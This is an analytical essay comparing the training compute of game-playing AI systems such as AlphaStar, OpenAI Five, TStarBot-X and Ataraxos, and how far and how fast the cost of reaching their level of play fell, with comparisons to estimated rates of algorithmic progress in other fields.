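OpenAI Five's hardware changed during its run, so its GPU figure is Rerun's multiplied by 770/150, the ratio of the operations that the two runs used for learning. OpenAI Five's step count is the number of steps in 45,000 years of play at one step every 133 milliseconds, and Rerun's is that number divided by the same ratio. ROA-Star's step count is calculated by assuming that all four of its agents trained as fast as the main one.

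SCC's row is almost empty because Wang and colleagues did not publish its hardware.

JueWu used about 1/65 as many GPU-days as OpenAI Five, but it learned a simpler game with a much smaller network, so the ratio is a poor measure of progress. The StarCraft II systems at least share a game, so the rest of the comparison is about them.

### How the ratio depends on the measure

Wang and colleagues compare SCC with AlphaStar in several units, and the size of the saving changes with each one.

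| Measure, per agent | AlphaStar | SCC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second, as Wang and colleagues count them | 50,000 | 800 | 62 |
| The same, over the longest run | 1.9 × 10^11 | 4.0 × 10^9 | 47 |
| New steps per second | 25,000 | 800 | 31 |
| New steps over the longest run | 9.5 × 10^10 | 4.0 × 10^9 | 24 |
| Years of play, against AlphaStar's October version | about 1,100 | 30 | 37 |
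| Years of play, against AlphaStar's January version | 200 | 30 | 7 |

The ratio of 62 double-counts AlphaStar's steps, and the ratio of 7 is based on an earlier, smaller version of AlphaStar. All the other ratios are above 20, so SCC's agents learned from at most a tenth as much experience as AlphaStar's.

Using less experience doesn't necessarily reduce computing by the same factor, because computing also depends on how often the learners reused each step and how many exploiters the league had. The claim that SCC used an order of magnitude less computing is plausible, but the published numbers establish that reduction only for experience.

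TStarBot-X allows a fuller comparison because Han and colleagues published their hardware next to AlphaStar's.

| Measure | AlphaStar ÷ TStarBot-X | The same, for a third of AlphaStar's run |
|---|---|---|
| New steps played | 56 | 19 |
| Steps processed | 23 | 7.6 |
| Accelerator-days | 16 | 5.5 |
| CPU core-days | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| Peak operations, V100 using 32-bit numbers | 64 | 21 |
| Peak operations, V100 using 16-bit numbers | 8 | 2.7 |

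The right-hand column is the fairer comparison because TStarBot-X learned only Zerg. There, it used slightly more CPU time than AlphaStar. Tencent reduced the cost of its learners but not the cost of running the game.

The number of games is an even worse measure of a training run's size. Han and colleagues counted 25.7 million matches in TStarBot-X's run, while SenseTime reported 100 million games for DI-star. That makes DI-star's run look four times as large, but its learners processed only about 10% more steps and it used fewer GPU-days, though on faster GPUs.

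### Converting chips into operations

Counting operations is fairer than counting device-days, but chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so the conversion depends on the number length the software uses. Google's figure of 123 × 10^12 operations per second for AlphaStar's TPU chip, or 61.5 × 10^12 per core, is for 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's V100 reaches about 125 × 10^12 with 16-bit numbers, but only about 15.7 × 10^12 with 32-bit ones. One V100 therefore equals about two TPU cores if it uses 16-bit numbers, but only about a quarter of one if it uses 32-bit numbers.

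At peak speed, the whole runs come to:

- AlphaStar: 135,168 × 61.5 × 10^12, or about 8,300 PFLOPS-days;
- TStarBot-X with 16-bit numbers: 8,208 × 125 × 10^12, or about 1,030 PFLOPS-days;
- TStarBot-X with 32-bit numbers: 8,208 × 15.7 × 10^12, or about 130 PFLOPS-days.

Hardware runs well below its peak speed in real training, and TStarBot-X's probably fell further below it than AlphaStar's. Each TStarBot-X learning GPU processed 210 steps per second, while each AlphaStar learning TPU core processed 390, even though AlphaStar's network was seven times as large. Han and colleagues note that their GPUs lacked RDMA, a fast connection between machines, which may be part of the reason. So the eightfold ratio at 16 bits is probably too low.

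Multiplying the number of steps by the size of the network gives another rough estimate. AlphaStar's learners processed 23 times as many steps through a network with 7 times as many parameters, a ratio of about 160. The number of operations is only loosely related to the number of parameters, so I trust this estimate less than the chip counts and find it useful mainly as an upper limit.

ROA-Star used much more hardware than TStarBot-X. Its 12,800 GPU-days amount to 1,600 PFLOPS-days at 16-bit precision or 200 at 32-bit, compared with about 2,800 for a third of AlphaStar's run. That is 1.7 to 14 times less compute. Tencent tested ROA-Star's level of play in 65 games against professionals.

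### Where the savings came from

The best evidence comes from experiments in which one team changed one thing and kept the game and hardware the same. Few teams could afford these experiments, so most of the estimates in the next table are rough.

| Source of the saving | Best evidence | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower target | One race instead of three | 3 times, by construction |
| Narrower target | One fixed line-up instead of 40 heroes, at Tencent | about 9 times in GPU-days |
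| Hindsight | Rerun against OpenAI Five | up to 5 times |
| Borrowed methods and human games | AlphaStar's tests without human data | very large, but nobody has measured a factor |
| Better hardware | Most cheaper systems used V100s | small before 2022 |
| Faster game-playing machinery | Tencent's shared GPU service for running policies | 1.5 times in CPU cores |
| New ideas | JueWu's curriculum | 1.3 times with 20 heroes, over 1.4 times with 40 |

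Tencent's training of JueWu shows how much compute a narrower target can save. Each teacher network learned one fixed line-up of ten heroes in 72 hours on 160 GPUs, or 480 GPU-days, while the 40-hero agent took 4,480. Ye and colleagues write that an agent limited to ten heroes quickly reaches professional level. If Tencent had stopped at ten heroes, it could have announced professional-level play with about a ninth of the GPU-days and no new ideas.

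No StarCraft II team ran a comparable test, so any estimate of the saving from training against one race on one map is a guess. Limiting the opponent to one race could by itself cut the cost by as much as a factor of three. But SCC, which trained only against Terran on one map, also became much better against the built-in Protoss and Zerg bots on maps it had not trained on. If that much skill carries over, the saving from facing only one race is less than threefold.

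The effect of hindsight is harder to separate. Rerun's fivefold saving came from running a finished recipe once, and every team after OpenAI and DeepMind had some of the same advantage. But those teams also spent compute on their own trial and error. Han and colleagues trained four versions of their league for a week each to compare them, which took 4 × 7 × 144 = 4,032 GPU-days, about half as much as the main run. That figure excludes the leagues that failed.

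#### What the later teams borrowed

Vinyals and colleagues tested several ways of using human games in a reduced setting, with Protoss against Protoss on one map and at most 10^10 training steps. The ratings below are on their Elo scale.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
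| The same, with a penalty for drifting away from that agent | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following the statistic z | 1,540 |

In AlphaStar, reinforcement learning added only 84 Elo points when the agent was free to forget what it had learned from people. A penalty for departing from the policy learned from human games, together with rewards for following strategies sampled from those games (the z rewards), added another 520. DeepMind developed both methods, and SCC, TStarBot-X and DI-star used them. Teams that began after October 2019 could skip the experiments that had led to these methods.

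The later teams also reused smaller parts of AlphaStar's method. TStarBot-X, for example, used an extra update from AlphaStar's learning rule that pushes the policy towards stretches of play that went better than predicted. In Vinyals and colleagues' tests against fixed opponents, changing how the agent learned to predict rewards raised its win rate from 49% to 73%, and adding this update raised it to 82%. Blizzard and DeepMind supplied the software interface to the game, and Blizzard supplied the recorded games.

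Small teams probably could not have found all these ideas on small budgets. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) separates improvements to language models that work at any scale from those that help only when a lot of computing power is used. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times on a small model. The improvements that needed scale gave gains of 10 to 50 times or more, and Josephson concludes that developers needed large amounts of computing power to find them.

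Josephson's experiments used one language model with 165 million parameters and relied on published results for the larger gains, so they provide little direct evidence about games. But AlphaStar's exploiters fit the pattern, because catching up quickly after each reset took far more computing power than Tencent had. A team that tested exploiters only at Tencent's scale might have dropped them as useless.

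#### Hardware and machinery

Hardware explains little of the fall before DI-star. JueWu, TStarBot-X and ROA-Star all trained on V100s, which Nvidia released in 2017, before AlphaStar's run. Hernandez and Brown estimated that hardware efficiency usually improves 11-fold over seven years, or about 1.4 times a year. DI-star used a newer chip, the A100, but for about as many GPU-days as TStarBot-X used V100s, so it may well have used more operations than TStarBot-X.

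Better use of the same hardware also helps. Tencent's engineers moved TStarBot-X's policies from CPUs to a shared pool of GPUs and cut the number of CPU cores needed for the same amount of new play by 34%. In image recognition, competitors in the DAWNBench contest cut the cost of training to a set accuracy by a factor of 184 in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold in four years. The rest of the savings came from cheaper cloud computing, faster chips and software that kept those chips busy. A comparison in dollars would therefore make the later game systems look even cheaper, but it would be a poorer measure of improvements in their algorithms.

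#### New ideas

JueWu's curriculum is the clearest case of an idea reducing training time, because Tencent trained towards the same rating with and without it and could measure the saving in hours.

Other teams kept the amount of computing fixed and measured strength. Han and colleagues trained their four leagues for a week each. The first was a copy of AlphaStar's league, and each later one added a feature to the one before: their new exploiters, then the hand-written rules, then the penalty for straying from the agent's recent self. To compare two leagues, they had every agent in one play 100 matches against every agent in the other, then used the results to work out how each league would do if both sides chose their best mix of agents.

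The new exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger but the league as a whole only slightly stronger. The rules added little. The penalty made both much stronger, which is better evidence that it works than the change Han and colleagues saw when they switched it on late in the main run. ROA-Star's new exploiters and opponent predictions also made a large difference on equal hardware.

These gains in strength, measured at one level of training compute, aren't enough to work out how much compute the new methods save. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an improvement as a shift in the curve that links training compute to capability. The saving is the extra compute the old method would need to match the new one. Measuring it requires training the old method until it catches up, and neither Tencent team did this for StarCraft II.

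We can still estimate an upper limit on how much the ideas contributed. TStarBot-X's learners processed 7.6 times fewer steps than a third of AlphaStar's did. That reduction reflects the single opposing race, the single map, the borrowed methods and the weaker final agent as well as Tencent's new ideas. If the narrower match-up cut the steps by even a factor of two or three, the ideas can't account for much more than a factor of three or four.

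Tencent's faithful copy of AlphaStar got stuck on early attacks, even though it had the same hardware and the same narrow target as TStarBot-X. The ideas may therefore have mattered more than a small multiplier suggests, because they may have decided whether the run worked at all. But the copy trained for at most a few weeks, compared with 57 days for TStarBot-X, and nobody knows whether it would have recovered with more training.

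### How fast the cost fell

The first cheaper systems appeared within about a year of the originals. Rerun finished training three months after OpenAI Five's match against OG. JueWu began its matches with professional teams in February 2020, ten months after that match. SCC beat two professionals in June 2020, eight months after AlphaStar's *Nature* paper and 18 months after AlphaStar's first wins over professionals. The first TStarBot-X paper came out 13 months after the *Nature* paper.

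These gaps understate how long copying took, because several of the projects were already under way. JueWu dates back to 2017 and SCC to around January 2019, so both teams had staff, clusters and working software before the originals finished. A team starting from nothing in October 2019 would presumably have needed longer.

The cost appears to have had one large drop around 2020, with no steady trend after it. In StarCraft II, the published runs went from 8,208 GPU-days for TStarBot-X to between 4,900 and 7,700 for DI-star, on faster chips, and then up to 12,800 for ROA-Star. With this larger run, Tencent got an agent that could hold its own against professionals who were looking for its weaknesses.

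This makes an annual rate misleading. Hernandez and Brown still calculated a rate for Rerun, whose fivefold saving in two months implies that the computing needed halves every 25 days. They cautioned that the figure came from one research group over a short period and belongs to a different regime from the long-term trends in image recognition and translation.

### Rates in other fields

Hernandez and Brown measured how many operations a later method needed to match an earlier one's performance. Later researchers have used other approaches, and the results differ widely.

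| Task | Fall in computing | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, to AlexNet's accuracy | 44 times | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Image recognition, to ResNet-50's accuracy | 10 times | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation, to the Seq2Seq model's quality | 61 times | 3 years | 6 months |
| Go, to AlphaGo Zero's level | 8 times | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, to OpenAI Five's level | 5 times | 2 months | 25 days |
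| Image recognition, Epoch AI's estimate | – | – | 9 months |
| Language models, Epoch AI's estimate | – | – | 8 months |
| Language models, MIRI's estimate for catching up | about 60 times a year | – | 2 months |

AlexNet is the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. Seven years later, the network EfficientNet matched its accuracy with 22 times fewer passes over the training images and half as many operations per pass, a 44-fold reduction in computation. Even this careful measurement depends on training choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, so if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in jumps often made a later network look two to four times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's level, with no meaningful change in the later network's final accuracy.

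The figure for Go is the closest parallel to Rerun. DeepMind built both AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, about a year apart. AlphaZero's whole run used 4.4 times fewer operations than AlphaGo Zero's, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. It therefore reached the same level with about 8 times fewer operations (4.4 × 700,000/390,000).

Epoch AI objects that this method depends heavily on the target performance level. If the target is easy, an old method can reach it with a bit more computing, so the new method seems to be only a small improvement. If the target is hard, the old method might need an almost unlimited amount of computing, which makes the improvement look enormous. Epoch AI found that the choice of target can change the estimated rate by about a factor of ten. Using its own model of a hundred image-recognition systems, it estimates that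 the computing needed halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

The objection applies fully to games. If the target is to beat StarCraft II's elite bot, DI-star's imitation agent needed about 130 GPU-days, but reaching the top ranks took at least 4,900 more GPU-days. JueWu's 40-hero test has a different problem. Tencent stopped the training on random line-ups before it reached the target, so the curriculum's saving is unknown. The saving would be a factor of 1.5 if training on random line-ups would have reached the target in 500 hours, against the curriculum's 336, and infinite if it would never have reached it.

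For language models, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 2.8 after one year and about 23 after three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) says that two other estimates agree almost exactly. One is a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the other is about threefold a year, from *The Price of Progress* (2025) by Gundlach and colleagues.

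I find the agreement less reassuring than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* estimates the saving in running a model, and there is no strong reason for that to match the saving in training one. Gundlach and colleagues took the falling price of using models with public parameters and divided out the falling price of hardware.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, comes closest to the question that the cheaper game systems raise. It examines how much less training compute later developers needed to reach a level that someone had already reached. The analysis fits a line through the models that each used the least training compute to date to reach a given score on an index of capabilities. The compute needed fell about 60-fold a year, halving about every two months.

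That estimate rests on subjective weights for the different levels of capability, so the exact number is uncertain. But the estimated rate is far faster than the eight-month halving, which makes sense because a developer who is catching up can use published methods, better data and the knowledge that the goal is reachable. SCC, TStarBot-X and Rerun were all catching up in this sense, so their savings don't show how fast game-playing algorithms were improving.

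### Stratego and Generals.io

Two more recent projects show how far the cost of strong play can fall when a team can also make the game run faster. Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces. In 2022, a DeepMind team published an agent that cost millions of dollars in computing but fell short of the best humans. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned more for winning.

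Ataraxos learned by self-play on 16 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs for one week. A second network, which guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, took 4 GPUs for four days. Together they used 128 GPU-days and cost a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues compare the main run with the 2022 system:

- the computing cost was about 500 times lower;
- the agent played about 30 times fewer games;
- it learned from about 100 times fewer examples.

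The factor of 30 reflects more efficient learning, since it doesn't depend on the speed of the chips or the code. The remaining factor of about 17 is the fall in cost per game, which combines the effects of newer GPUs, a simulator that runs on the GPU, and a change in what the agent learns from. Because Ataraxos was much stronger than the 2022 system, the saving at equal strength would be larger.

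After each batch of games, Ataraxos trains only on the moves whose results differed most from the forecast. Sokota and colleagues found that this made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and, to their surprise, also helped it learn more from each game and reach a higher final level. Their tests of the design removed parts without retuning the other settings, so a version without one of these parts might do better with some retuning.

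Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used the same trick in a real-time strategy game and also halved the cost of each round (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*). A saving that two teams measured in two different games is much more likely to carry over to a third than a setting tuned for Dota 2.

In Generals.io, players spread armies over a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares, under fog of war, and try to capture the enemy's general. Straka and colleagues trained a network with 15 million parameters on four GPUs for seven days (28 GPU-days). The agent then played on the game's public one-against-one ranking for two months and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

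The recipe leaves out most of what made AlphaStar expensive. The agent trained only against its current self, without exploiters, old opponents or human games, and was rewarded only for winning. At first the two generals started 2 to 6 squares apart, so that even random play would sometimes capture one, and the distance grew in five stages to the full 17 to 28 squares. An earlier Generals.io agent from the same group used human games, extra rewards and a population of opponents, but reached only the top 25.

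AlphaStar's league may still have been necessary. In DeepMind's reduced test, plain self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from mixing in older opponents, but the self-play agent forgot more. Its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. Generals.io also has far fewer kinds of units and strategies than StarCraft II, and Straka and colleagues chose it partly because it is light enough to train on one GPU.

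Much of their saving came from rewriting the game to run on the GPU together with the network. The new simulator reached 42.8 million game turns per second on one H200, a recent Nvidia GPU, compared with 8,800 for the older simulator on a 64-thread CPU machine. Ataraxos, whose simulator is similarly fast, trained on 208 billion steps in a week on 16 GPUs. That is about ten times as many new steps as TStarBot-X played in 57 days with 144 GPUs and 13,440 CPU cores.

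StarCraft II teams couldn't do this with Blizzard's engine, which is why their CPU bills for a single race hardly fell.
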